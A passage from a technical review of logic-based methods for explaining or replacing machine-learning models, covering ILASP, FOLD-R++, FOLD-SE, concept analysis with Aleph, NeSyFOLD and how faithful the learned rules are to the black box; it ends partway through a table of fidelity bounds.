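Fidelity is almost perfect when the noise is very small, but the task is then almost trivial, because over 90 per cent of the altered pairs can have the same label and one constraint is enough. Suppose a network ranks a pasta dish above a stew that takes longer and contains more meat. "More pasta", "less time" and "less meat" would each reproduce nearly all the answers, so fidelity can't show which of them influenced the ranking. The same problem arose with the molecules that had few neighbours. The ground-truth score also falls at this level of noise, and Fossemò and colleagues prefer $\sigma = 0.1$, partly because they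 suspect overfitting below it.

At that level, fidelity depends heavily on the choice of features. It is 79.9 per cent without PCA, 86.1 per cent with eight components and 94.2 per cent with 17, which keep 34 of the 48 features. In the global test with 105 pairs, however, eight components did slightly better than 17.

The averages leave out the 5 to 10 per cent of cases in which ILASP returned an empty theory, because Fossemò and colleagues consider it unclear how to test one. Under their own definitions, however, an empty theory can be tested. Every recipe has a cost of zero when there are no constraints, so the theory predicts a tie for every pair. These cases arose where the network had labelled 90 to 95 per cent of the altered pairs "uncertain", so a tie was probably the right prediction for most of the original pairs too. Including these cases might well have raised the reported fidelity.

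The weighting of the altered pairs also needs a correction. ILASP is supposed to prioritize pairs close to the original, but the paper sets the penalty for getting a pair wrong equal to its distance from the original. Taken literally, this prioritizes the farthest pairs. The program may invert the distance first, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

Local theories have higher fidelity than global ones, but each applies to only one pair. With 105 training pairs, a global theory takes 971 seconds and a local one takes 192, so the global theory takes less time overall when explaining more than five pairs.

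### Doing without feature importance

ILASP learns directly from the model's outputs, so it avoids the approximations that LIME and SHAP make. It doesn't need the model's training data, which makes it useful for checking a model for bias when that data is private, as D'Asaro and colleagues proposed in 2020. Someone still has to supply items to query the model with and describe them in terms that ILASP can use.

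Without feature importance, ILASP has to find the relevant features itself, and this search makes it slow. PCA shortens the search, but it selects features by how they vary across the recipes and ignores the network. Suppose a network relies on mushrooms more than any other ingredient, but mushrooms appear in recipes independently of other ingredients. The first eight components may then give mushrooms little weight. Indirect PCA would remove them, and ILASP could not learn a theory that mentions them.

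ILASP also can't identify which of several equally short and accurate theories uses the same features as the model, as in the pasta dish and stew example. Importance scores could help with both problems. Fossemò and colleagues mention Pref-SHAP, a method that calculates Shapley values for pairwise comparisons but doesn't produce rules. Its scores could replace PCA as the filter or help choose between tied theories, though this would bring back the approximations that ILASP avoids.

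## FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE: learning default rules without a black box

ILASP doesn't use feature importance, but it still learns from a black box's predictions. If a short logic program predicts about as well as the black box, a bank could instead learn the program from its own records and use it to decide on loans, so there would be no separate model to explain. Gupta's group has moved in this direction since 2021 with FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE, which learn default rules directly from tabular data.

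### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, and that these models don't have to be less accurate. When the columns of a table are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

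Rudin also objects that an explanation can't match the black box perfectly, because one that did could replace it. If an explanation matches the model's predictions in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which ones. Even an explanation that gives the same predictions may use different features from the model.

Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict who will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the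 entries for these factors, about 73 per cent of the forms contain an error.

COMPAS also illustrates the reply to Rudin. The three rules could replace COMPAS in future cases, but they can't explain a score it has already given a defendant. Outside auditors can't read COMPAS, so they have to approximate it from its outputs. A company that buys a model without its training data can query the model but may have nothing to learn a replacement from. Research on explaining existing models therefore continues. *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions* describes a growing literature that treats a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions, and objects that this leaves out the model's confidence.

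Rudin's argument is strongest when the user is free to choose the model, as Shakerin and Gupta were in the LIME-FOLD experiments. In *FOLD-SE*, Wang and Gupta (2022) give a practical reason for learning rules without a black-box model. They write that the model being explained limits the performance and efficiency of methods such as TREPAN.

### Mixed columns and running totals

FOLD-R++ keeps FOLD's defaults and exceptions, but it accepts columns that mix numbers and words, and users don't have to convert them to intervals or yes-or-no columns first. It treats a missing value as another word, and a comparison such as "at most 3" or "more than 3" is false for any word.

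Wang and Gupta work through a column with 15 values. Suppose that these are the number of years that seven approved and eight declined applicants have spent in their jobs, with a word for those who have no such number:

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | retired | self-employed | student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – | – |
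| Declined | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Running total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |

The running totals, or prefix sums, count the applicants at or below each value. To test "more than 3", FOLD-R++ subtracts the totals at 3 from the totals for all numbers. The literal covers $4-1=3$ approved applicants and $5-5=0$ declined ones. Without running totals, the learner would have to reread every row for each threshold. With 1,000 different values in 1,000 rows, that would take a million comparisons, whereas the running totals need one sort and one pass. *FOLD-R++* reports that the algorithm is orders of magnitude more efficient than FOLD-R.

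FOLD-SE adds the negations of the two comparisons. "Not at most 2" is true of every number above 2 and of every word, so it covers all seven approved applicants and four declined ones. It is also true of a missing value, so an applicant who leaves the field blank satisfies it.

### A new score and a minimum size for rules

FOLD-SE replaces information gain with a score called Magic Gini Impurity. Let $tp$ and $fp$ be the numbers of positives and negatives that a literal covers, $fn$ and $tn$ the numbers of positives and negatives that it leaves out, and $N$ the total. The values in the worked example follow the formula

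$$\text{score} = -\frac{\sqrt{tp \cdot fp} + \sqrt{tn \cdot fn}}{N}$$

A perfect split scores 0, since each product is zero when its group contains only one class. "More than 3" covers three approved applicants and leaves out four approved and eight declined ones, so it scores $-\sqrt{8 \times 4}/15$, about −0.38. "Not at most 2" scores $-\sqrt{7 \times 4}/15$, about −0.35. This is the highest score in the column, so FOLD-SE selects it.

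Wang and Gupta print a different formula. It gives impurities of 0.22 for "more than 3" and 0.23 for "not at most 2". Lower impurity is better, so this formula would favour the first literal. Anyone who reimplements FOLD-SE from the printed formula may get different rules.

The clause now covers four declined applicants and seven approved ones. By default, FOLD-SE adds literals until the clause covers at most half as many negatives as positives, so it adds another here. Once a clause meets this limit, FOLD-SE searches for exceptions.

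FOLD-SE also discards any clause that covers too few training examples, by default fewer than 0.5 per cent of them. This deals with what Wang and Gupta call the long-tail effect. From the Adult data, FOLD-R++ learned nine clauses, three for the income class and six for exceptions. The first two covered 3,428 and 1,999 people in the test data, the third covered one person, and five of the exception clauses covered nobody. FOLD-SE learned only two clauses, here with simplified names:

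```
low_income(X) :- not married(X),
                 capital_gain(X,G), G =< 6849.
low_income(X) :- married(X),
                 capital_gain(X,G), G =< 5013,
                 education(X,E), E =< 12.
```

The rules classify unmarried people as earning at most $50,000 unless they have large capital gains. Married people must also have an education level of 12 or lower to be classified this way. LIME-FOLD learned six rules from this dataset.

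On 18 datasets, the new score alone reduced FOLD-R++'s average number of rules from 17.5 to 8.3 with almost no change in accuracy. The full FOLD-SE algorithm reduced the average further, to 4.3. Wang and Gupta don't know why the score helps so much. It makes almost no difference in ordinary decision trees, which average 636 nodes with the new score and 615 with information gain.

### Accuracy, rules and running time

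Wang and Gupta used ten-fold cross-validation to compare both learners with a neural network, XGBoost and RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. The table shows seven of their 19 two-class datasets.

| Dataset | XGBoost, accuracy | Neural network, accuracy | RIPPER, accuracy | FOLD-R++, accuracy | FOLD-SE, accuracy | RIPPER, rules | FOLD-R++, rules | FOLD-SE, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
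| heart | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 5.4 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| autism | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 10.3 | 25.4 | 9.9 |
| diabetes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| cars | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| EEG | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 43.4 | 69.1 | 5.1 |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 41.4 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Rain in Australia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 180.1 | 48.2 | 2.5 |

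Over the 17 datasets on which XGBoost and the neural network both finished, XGBoost and FOLD-SE each average 0.88 and the neural network about 0.85. This seems to support Rudin, but XGBoost did suspiciously badly on a few datasets. On EEG it scored 0.64, while a single decision tree scored 0.85 in the same paper. On diabetes, XGBoost was right only 66 per cent of the time, and its precision and recall imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. Wang and Gupta kept XGBoost's settings simple, and better settings might have put it ahead of FOLD-SE.

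On the large Adult and Rain in Australia datasets, the more common class makes up between 76 and 80 per cent of the rows, so FOLD-SE's two or three rules are only a few points more accurate than always predicting that class. RIPPER did worse than this baseline on both datasets, so it is a weak comparison there. The loss of accuracy from shorter programs is clearest on EEG, where FOLD-SE learned 5 rules instead of FOLD-R++'s 69 but was five points less accurate.

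On Rain in Australia, a dataset with 145,460 rows, FOLD-SE took 10 seconds and FOLD-R++ took 26, while the neural network took about 4 minutes, XGBoost 6 minutes and RIPPER 52 minutes. XGBoost and the neural network needed a separate yes-or-no column for each category in the mixed datasets. On a credit-card dataset this required about 39 GB of memory, and both failed on a computer with 16 GB, while FOLD-SE used 53 MB. The encoding may also explain part of the difference in speed, since XGBoost was faster on a dataset of dry beans described by measurements, taking 6.0 seconds compared with 9.5 for the multi-class version of FOLD-SE.

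### Confidence values and later tests

Bare rules can look more certain than they are. A clause that has classified one applicant correctly looks the same as one that has classified a thousand. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *CON-FOLD*, therefore attach a confidence value to each rule in an extension of FOLD-RM, the multi-class version of FOLD-R++. They use the centre of the Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, with its width parameter set to 3. For a rule that is right on $c$ of the $n$ examples it covers, this gives

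$$\text{confidence} = \frac{c + 4.5}{n + 9}$$

A rule that is right on its only example gets a score of 0.55, one that is right on 9 of 10 gets 0.71, and one that is right on 900 of 1,000 gets 0.90. If the labels came from a black box instead of the data, the same score would estimate each rule's fidelity to the black box.

McGinness and Baumgartner point out that FOLD-SE's code isn't public. This has limited its use by others. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) used FOLD-R++ instead of the newer algorithms partly because of "accessibility constraints".

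In *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025), Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues ran FOLD-SE through a web tool. Wang and Gupta are co-authors, so this isn't an independent test. Across ten datasets, FOLD-SE averaged 88.5 per cent accuracy and FOLD-R++ averaged 88.2 per cent, but the gap varied widely by dataset, with FOLD-SE 17 points ahead on sonar and nine points behind on autism.

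Murthy and colleagues' comparison with XGBoost is less credible. FOLD-SE classified five of seven datasets perfectly, including one on types of glass where XGBoost reached only 72 per cent. It scored 99 per cent on the dry bean dataset, compared with 90 per cent in Wang and Gupta's own experiment. Murthy and colleagues had added an ID column to the tables for FOLD-SE. If the rows were sorted by class, FOLD-SE could have predicted the class from the ID alone.

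*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) nonetheless claims that all versions of FOLD match the accuracy of deep learning. The results above support this at most for tabular data, where rule learners in general have a mixed record. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) compared thirteen interpretable methods on 30 tabular datasets and found that modern rule learners "struggle to compete with CART", a decision-tree algorithm from 1984.

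Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, uses FOLD-SE's rules to work out what a person would have to change to get a different decision, while respecting causal links between features. This advice applies to a bank's real decisions if the bank decides by these rules, but if the rules only approximate a black box, an applicant could follow the advice and still be declined.

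### Was feature importance necessary?

Wang and Gupta don't compare FOLD-SE with SHAP-FOLD, but a rough comparison is possible because six datasets appear in the experiments on all five systems: breast-w, kidney, voting, autism, ionosphere and heart. The average F1 scores are:

| System | Uses feature importance | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-FOLD | yes | 0.89 |
| SHAP-FOLD | yes | 0.90 |
| SHAP-FOIL | yes | 0.92 |
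| FOLD-R++ | no | 0.92 |
| FOLD-SE | no | 0.92 |

The experiments may have split the data differently or counted different classes as positive, which changes F1, so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, the two learners without LIME or SHAP do at least as well as the others, so feature importance was not necessary for finding short, accurate rules on these datasets. It might still improve FOLD-SE, but this comparison does not test that.

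The comparison also can't show which system best explains a model. On Rain in Australia, XGBoost is wrong on 16 per cent of the rows and FOLD-SE on 18 per cent, so the two could agree on between 66 and 98 per cent of them. To explain XGBoost, FOLD-SE would have to learn from XGBoost's predictions instead of the weather records. It could also learn from a model's internal parts, as later work does with neural network units. Running FOLD-SE on those predictions with and without SHAP's guidance would show whether feature importance makes the rules more faithful, but Wang and Gupta don't report such a test.

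## What each system takes from the model: outputs or internals

Some of the systems described earlier use only a model's outputs, while others also read its internals, and their names don't reliably indicate which. For example, a bank could run LIME-FOLD on a model it can reach only over the internet, but SHAP-FOLD needs the file containing the model's trees.

The table shows where each system gets its labels and its information about which features are relevant, whether it reads the model's internals, and whether its theories are local or global.

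| System | Source of the labels | Source of relevance information | Reads internals? | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-FOLD | the model's predictions | LIME, from queries | no | global |
| LIME-Aleph | the model's scores for altered images | LIME, from queries | no | local |
| ILASP | the model's predictions | none from the model (PCA on the recipes) | no | both |
| Deep relational machine method | the model's predictions for similar molecules | a chemist's ranking | no, apart from the list of input features | local |
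| SHAP-FOLD | the dataset | Shapley values from TreeExplainer | yes: the trees | global |
| SHAP-FOIL | the dataset | Shapley values of the support vectors | yes: support vectors, their weights and the kernel | global |

Although SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL read internals, they take their labels from the dataset, so their rules can disagree with the model. Suppose an SVM approves 40 applicants with a certain combination of feature values, but the bank had declined 10 of them. A clause that covers exactly these 40 agrees with the SVM on all of them. SHAP-FOIL tests the clause against the bank's decisions, where it is only 75 per cent accurate, and discards it if the required accuracy is 85 per cent.

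LIME-FOLD makes little use of the predictions it collects. With 270 patients and 1,000 altered copies of each, it queries the model 270,270 times. FOLD receives labels only for the 270 real patients, and the predictions for the altered copies only affect which facts it receives. TREPAN, by contrast, uses the predictions from its own queries as labels.

### Where SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL fit

In the SHAP-FOIL paper, Shakerin and Gupta divide rule extraction into pedagogical and decompositional methods but don't say which kind SHAP-FOIL is. "Pedagogical" fits it poorly because SHAP-FOIL uses the support vectors, their weights and the kernel to decide which examples belong together. They also describe it as an algorithm to "open up" SVMs. They classify SVM+Prototypes as decompositional because it focuses on support vectors, and by that standard SHAP-FOIL is decompositional too. Calling it "eclectic",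 the term for hybrids, would also be defensible, since general-purpose SHAP methods calculate their scores from the SVM's outputs.

The version of SHAP-FOLD that Shakerin and Gupta tested works only on tree models because it uses TreeExplainer. They call the system "model agnostic", meaning that it works with any type of model, but this is true only of the mining step, which needs just a table of feature values and scores. If Kernel SHAP replaced TreeExplainer, SHAP-FOLD could explain any model from queries, though much more slowly.

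SHAP-FOIL has no such substitute, because a model's outputs don't include the weights of its support vectors. The support vectors are also training records, so a bank that gave them to an outside auditor would disclose real applicants' details.

Reading internals can produce different scores for models that behave identically. Suppose that of 100 applicants to the tiny bank, 40 have both a steady job and a clean record, 10 have only the job, 10 have only the record and 40 have neither. One tree tests the job first, and another tests the record first. Both approve exactly the 40 applicants with both, so no query can distinguish them. For an approved applicant, TreeExplainer gives the job 0.45 and the record 0.15 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. The scores differ because TreeExplainer weights each branch by its share of the training rows, and those shares depend on which test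 comes first.

SHAP-FOLD would still learn the same clause from both trees, even though access to the trees changes the scores. The two scores add up to 0.6 in each case, so the pair has a higher utility than either condition alone.

### Same outputs, same theory

LIME-FOLD, LIME-Aleph and ILASP can never distinguish two models that give the same answers. Let $D_f$ be the list of inputs that a system sends to model $f$, together with the answers, and let $A$ be the procedure that turns such a list into a theory. If another model $h$ gives the same answer to every query, then

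$$D_f = D_h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(D_f) = A(D_h)$$

as long as any random choices in the procedure are the same. This holds even if the system chooses later queries on the basis of earlier answers, because those choices will be the same too.

The tiny bank, for example, could replace its tree with a model that gives one point for a steady job and one for a clean record, and approves anyone with two points. It could also use a list of all the approved combinations. Either way, the learner would produce `approve(X) :- steady_job(X), not arrears(X)`. The clause correctly describes what all these models output, but not how they compute it.

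An applicant may not care about the difference, but an engineer who wants to change the model would. Lowering the pass mark from two points to one would make the points model approve anyone with either quality. The list has no pass mark, so the same change would require new entries. The clause doesn't help the engineer predict the effect of editing the model's parts.

A model's outputs can show which inputs matter, but not how the model gets from those inputs to the answer. For example, if a model uses income and ignores years in the job, changing each while holding the other fixed will show this, even if the two nearly always rise together in the bank's records.

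Alsowail and colleagues translate a neural network into logic in two steps. First, a decision tree learns to imitate the network's outputs, and then a program converts the tree into rules. They describe this as an exact translation of the network, but only the second step is exact, as they acknowledge later in the paper. They also build a new network from the rules and point out that it cannot make a prediction outside them, but the original network still can.

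### Inputs that nobody tried

A theory learned from queries is also untested on inputs that were not queried. Fossemò and colleagues include this limit in their definition, under which a theory explains a model only on a particular region of inputs. Even within that region, a system usually has the model's outputs for only a sample of inputs.

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who works for one company, even if they have arrears, and one applicant in a thousand works there. With 105 random queries, as in many of the ILASP experiments, there is a 90 per cent chance that none involves an employee of that company. The theory would then predict the wrong decision for employees with arrears, and readers couldn't detect the error from the theory alone.

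With 5,000 queries, the chance of missing all the employees falls below 1 per cent, but the sample would include only about five of them, which may be too few. FOLD-SE's default minimum of 0.5 per cent would rule out any clause that covers fewer than 25 examples. Someone who could read the model's trees might find a branch that tests for the company even if the sample contained none of its employees. SHAP-FOLD might miss that branch, because it never lists the branches and its utilities favour frequent patterns.

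Altering inputs can also cause the opposite problem, where a system tests the model on cases that won't occur in practice. Shakerin and Gupta note that LIME alters each feature in isolation and so ignores interactions between features. Like the approximations in SHAP, it may therefore query the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

### What queries make possible

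A method that uses only a model's outputs works on almost any model, which is its main advantage. The ILASP group, for example, used the same learner for SVMs and neural networks. A bank could also compare an old model with a new one by learning a theory from each with the same features and settings, even if one model is an SVM and the other a neural network. If only the new model's theory contains a condition on age, the bank can investigate that difference.

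Querying also leaves the model unchanged. Fossemò and colleagues point out that explaining a finished model does not reduce its accuracy, whereas building a transparent model from the start may involve a trade-off. The owner does not have to reveal the model's parameters, so an auditor can examine a commercial model through the same interface that customers use, which would be impossible with SHAP-FOIL.

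The number of queries may become a practical limit. At ten answers per second, the 270,270 queries in the LIME-FOLD example would take seven and a half hours. An ILASP theory based on 105 pairs needs only 105 answers, although the learning afterwards takes longer. LIME-Aleph needs the queries that LIME makes for one image, plus one for each pair of regions it swaps.

### Concept analysis with Aleph

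Rules about images need words for what the images contain. In LIME-Aleph, Rabold and colleagues obtained colours and positions from the pixels, though the network might represent these properties completely differently. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid instead looked for human concepts inside the network and gave these to Aleph.

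A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which responds to some pattern and produces a map of where in the image it responds. At any location, the layer therefore provides a list of numbers $v$, one per filter. These numbers are activations. For a concept $c$, such as "nose", the researchers learn a list of weights $v_c$ and a threshold $t_c$. They mark the concept as present wherever

$$\langle v_c, v\rangle > t_c$$

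where $\langle v_c, v\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three filters, activations of (2, 0, 1) and weights of (1, −1, 0.5), the sum is 2.5. If the threshold is 2, the method marks a nose at that location. In practice the detector looks at a window of neighbouring locations, so that it can take in the whole nose.

The weights varied from one training run to the next, so Rabold and colleagues normalised and averaged the results of 15 runs. They tried several layers for each concept and kept the best one. Even then, the detected areas matched the true areas only roughly. Their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeded 0.22 for every concept, out of a possible 1. Precise outlines aren't necessary because the next step uses only the centre of the largest marked area (or the two largest, for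 eyes).

From these centres, a program writes facts such as `isa(a,nose)` and `top_of(a,b)`. The network's predictions determine which images are positive examples, and Aleph learns a rule from the facts. This rule is meant to cover all the images, not just one.

Rabold and colleagues tested the method on what they call the Picasso dataset. It contains collages of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth are either in their normal places or mixed up. They pasted the features onto a blank face in both classes, so that the networks couldn't tell the classes apart by traces of the editing. They trained three well-known image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) on 18,002 collages, and each classified over 99 per cent of the 1,998 test images correctly. Aleph learned from 100 of these test images, namely the 50 in each predicted class about which the network was least certain. For VGG16, with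 new variable names, it learned:

```
face(X) :- contains(X,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(X,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B),
           contains(X,C), top_of(C,A).
```

The rule requires a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. It doesn't mention eyes, but it is sufficient if every image has the same four parts, arranged in some order in the same four places. The two eyes are interchangeable, so there are 12 possible arrangements. The nose can be above the mouth and below something else only if it is in its normal place and the mouth is at the bottom. That leaves the top two places for the eyes, so the rule accepts only the correct arrangement.

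The rules agree with the three networks on 99.05 to 99.75 per cent of the test images, but this reveals little about how the networks work internally. The VGG16 rule amounts to the definition of a normal face in this dataset. Applied to correct facts, it would agree more than 99 per cent of the time with any network that is over 99 per cent accurate, however that network works. Aleph learned the same rule for ResNeXt-50, which has a different architecture.

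Finding a concept in the activations shows that the network has the information, but not that it uses it. Testing whether it does would require changing the activations that represent the nose and checking whether the output changes. Rabold and colleagues mention TCAV, a related method that measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept, but they don't include such a test.

They acknowledge that their chosen concepts may not match the features behind the network's decisions. One of their suggestions is to start with many more concepts, since ILP is good at rejecting irrelevant ones. But each concept required 500 images with its location marked, so fifty concepts would need 25,000 markings. Clustering the activations can find concepts without this work, but people may not be able to interpret the clusters.

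### Mapping networks

*Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses additional neural networks, called mapping networks, to read concepts from the main network's activations. Each mapping network takes some of those activations as input and predicts whether a concept chosen by a person applies. An ILP system then receives these predictions as facts and the main network's output as the label.

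Suppose a network recognises freight trains in pictures, and one mapping network detects long wagons while another detects passenger cars. From many pictures, the ILP system might learn:

```
freight(X) :- long_wagon(X), not passenger_car(X).
```

On a synthetic image classification task, Ferreira and colleagues learned theories that were consistent with both existing theories of the task and the network's predictions. As with the faces, agreement with a known theory is encouraging but can't show that the network follows the same steps. There is also less reason to expect the method to work on real photographs, which have no complete theory to check the result against.

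Reading concepts from activations is most useful when the network makes a mistake. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) says that one purpose of explanations is to help people assess when a system is right or wrong. If a freight train has a long wagon but the mapping network finds none, the theory above correctly predicts that the main network will reject the picture. It also suggests why, since information about the wagon may have been lost before the final decision. If a person listed the facts from the picture instead, they would include the wagon, and the theory would wrongly predict that the main network accepts the picture.

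This diagnosis depends on the reliability of the mapping network, which may have missed a wagon that the main network detected. A powerful mapping network can also make the opposite error by computing a concept from details that the main network never combines. The weighted sums that Rabold and colleagues use are less prone to this error because they can do less computation.

Fossemò and colleagues consider Ferreira's method potentially more accurate than their own use of ILASP, but note that it applies only to neural networks and requires extra labelling. They also write that it isn't post hoc, meaning that it can't explain a model after training has finished. That seems too strict, since a mapping network only reads the main network's activations, and training it needn't alter that network. Access is a more serious restriction, because an interface that returns only the predicted class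 doesn't provide activations.

### NeSyFOLD: rules over filters

Both of these methods begin with concepts that people have chosen, whereas NeSyFOLD starts with the network's own filters, which are named later. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how NeSyFOLD works on a trained convolutional network such as VGG16. The system runs all the training images through the network and collects the responses of the filters in the last convolutional layer. It reduces these to a table of ones and zeros, from which FOLD-SE-M, a multi-class version of FOLD-SE, learns default rules with exceptions.

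In an invented example, the rules for pictures of rooms might include:

```
kitchen(X) :- f12(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)     :- f40(X).
```

Here `f12` and `f40` hold if filters 12 and 40 are active for the picture. The program classifies a picture as a kitchen if filter 12 is active and filter 40 isn't. Every condition refers to something the network computes, but a reader can't judge the rule without knowing what the filters respond to, for example that filter 12 responds to ovens and filter 40 to beds.

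*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) presents a method for naming such units. The method extends NetDissect, which records where a unit is active and finds the concept on a fixed list that overlaps most with those places, measured by intersection over union. The newer method also tries combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a unit is active at 100 places, 80 of which show water, and water appears at 200 places in total. The score for "water" is $80/(100+200-80)$, or 0.36. If half of the water is blue and the unit responds to only 5 of the blue places, the score for "water and not blue" is $75/(100+100-75)$, or 0.60. The longer name fits better, but it is still wrong for many places. Once the name replaces a filter number in a rule, the reader cannot see this mismatch. If the filter called "bed" also responds to sofas, the exception in the room example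 will block some pictures that show no bed.

Naming the units also brings back the work of labelling, because the method needs labels showing where each concept on its list appears in the images. A unit that responds to something not on the list, or to several unrelated things, may not get a useful name.

If each filter gets only one entry per picture, the table of ones and zeros records whether the filter was active but not where. If separate filters respond to eyes, noses and mouths, a normal face and a mixed-up one will have the same row, and no rule can distinguish them. A filter that responds to a larger arrangement, such as a nose above a mouth, would solve this, but the network must already have one. Aleph can instead construct the arrangement from the positions that concept analysis provides.

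*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that the rule sets became smaller, often by more than 60 per cent, without losing accuracy or fidelity. Smaller rule sets are easier to read, and a program with fewer filters also needs fewer names. But a percentage doesn't show whether the final program is short, since a 60 per cent reduction still leaves 40 rules out of 100.

NeSyFOLD can also use the rules to make decisions. The filters still process the picture, but the rules replace the network's final layers and produce the classification. The rules therefore describe that step exactly, because they carry it out. They still only approximate the original network, whose final layers can use the exact strength and position of each filter's response. The computation inside the filters remains opaque.

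According to the survey, convolutional networks suit this approach because they are modular, with individual filters that naturally detect local visual concepts. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends NeSyFOLD to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Vision transformers don't have the same kind of ready-made detectors, so an extension has to obtain suitable units another way to build the table that FOLD-SE-M learns from. If this means adding and training new units, the resulting rules describe the modified network and may not describe the original.

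## How faithful the learned theories are

Measuring fidelity requires only comparing the rules' predictions with the black box's on the same cases, yet the papers on LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL contain no score that clearly measures it. The accuracies published for SHAP-FOIL do make it possible to calculate limits on its fidelity.

### What the published scores measure

Shakerin and Gupta conclude from F1 scores that SHAP-FOIL's fidelity is high, but these scores must measure accuracy against the labels in the data, not agreement with the SVM. Their table gives F1 scores for the SVM itself as well as for Aleph and SHAP-FOIL. If the scores measured agreement with the SVM, the SVM would score 1 on all eight datasets. It does so only on autism, and it scores 0.80 on the heart data.

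LIME-FOLD's scores could measure either fidelity or accuracy, depending on which labels Shakerin and Gupta used for scoring. If they used XGBoost's predictions, from which the rules were learned, the scores measure fidelity. Aleph's scores on the unfiltered data can only measure accuracy, because that run involved no model. The comparison would then be between fidelity and accuracy, and part of LIME-FOLD's lead over plain Aleph could come from the different labels, since a model's predictions are often less noisy than the true labels. If Shakerin and Gupta used the true labels, the comparison is fair, but the scores don't measure fidelity.

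SHAP-FOLD learns from the dataset's labels, and Shakerin and Gupta report scores only for its rules and for Aleph. They don't report the accuracy of the XGBoost models, so readers can't even estimate how often the rules and the models disagree.

Researchers did measure fidelity for several related systems, though sometimes on the same cases from which the rules came:

| System | What the score compares the rules with | Cases used for the score |
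|---|---|---|
| LIME-FOLD | unclear: true labels or XGBoost's predictions | held-out rows, after filtering |
| SHAP-FOLD | probably the true labels | not stated |
| SHAP-FOIL | the true labels | not stated |
| LIME-Aleph | the network's answers | the altered images that Aleph learned from |
| Deep relational machine method | the network's answers | the neighbours that guided the search |
| ILASP | the network's answers | pairs kept out of the learning |
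| Aleph with concept analysis | the network's answers | mostly new test images |

### Limits on SHAP-FOIL's fidelity

Suppose the model $f$ is wrong on a share $e_f$ of the cases, the rules $g$ are wrong on a share $e_g$, and both are wrong on a share $b$. With two classes, the model and the rules disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The share of disagreements $D$ is therefore

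$$D = (e_f - b) + (e_g - b) = e_f + e_g - 2b$$

The overlap $b$ can't be negative, and it can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Putting in these two extremes gives

$$|e_f - e_g| \;\le\; D \;\le\; e_f + e_g$$

so disagreement is at least the gap in accuracy and at most the sum of the error rates. The same limits hold with more than two classes. They require that both accuracies come from the same cases and the same true labels.

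On the heart data, the SVM has an accuracy of 0.80 and SHAP-FOIL's rules have an accuracy of 0.90, so fidelity is between 70 and 90 per cent. Out of 100 patients, the SVM is wrong about 20 and the rules about 10. The two disagree on 10 patients if the SVM is also wrong about all 10 that the rules get wrong, and on 30 if they are never wrong about the same patient. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 2 patients and they would disagree on 26, but in practice both are likely to misclassify patients with unusual results.

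The rules' higher accuracy means that their predictions differ from the SVM's for at least one patient in ten. They can reproduce at most 10 of the SVM's 20 errors, so an engineer who used the six clauses to find the SVM's mistakes would miss at least half of them.

The table shows the same calculation for all eight datasets, and its last column shows it for Aleph, which learned from the data without using the SVM. The published accuracies have only two decimals, so each limit could be off by about a percentage point.

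| Dataset | SVM, accuracy | SHAP-FOIL, accuracy | Aleph, accuracy | SHAP-FOIL's agreement with the SVM | Aleph's agreement with the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-j | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 67–99% | 62–94% |
| breast-w | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 91–99% | 89–97% |
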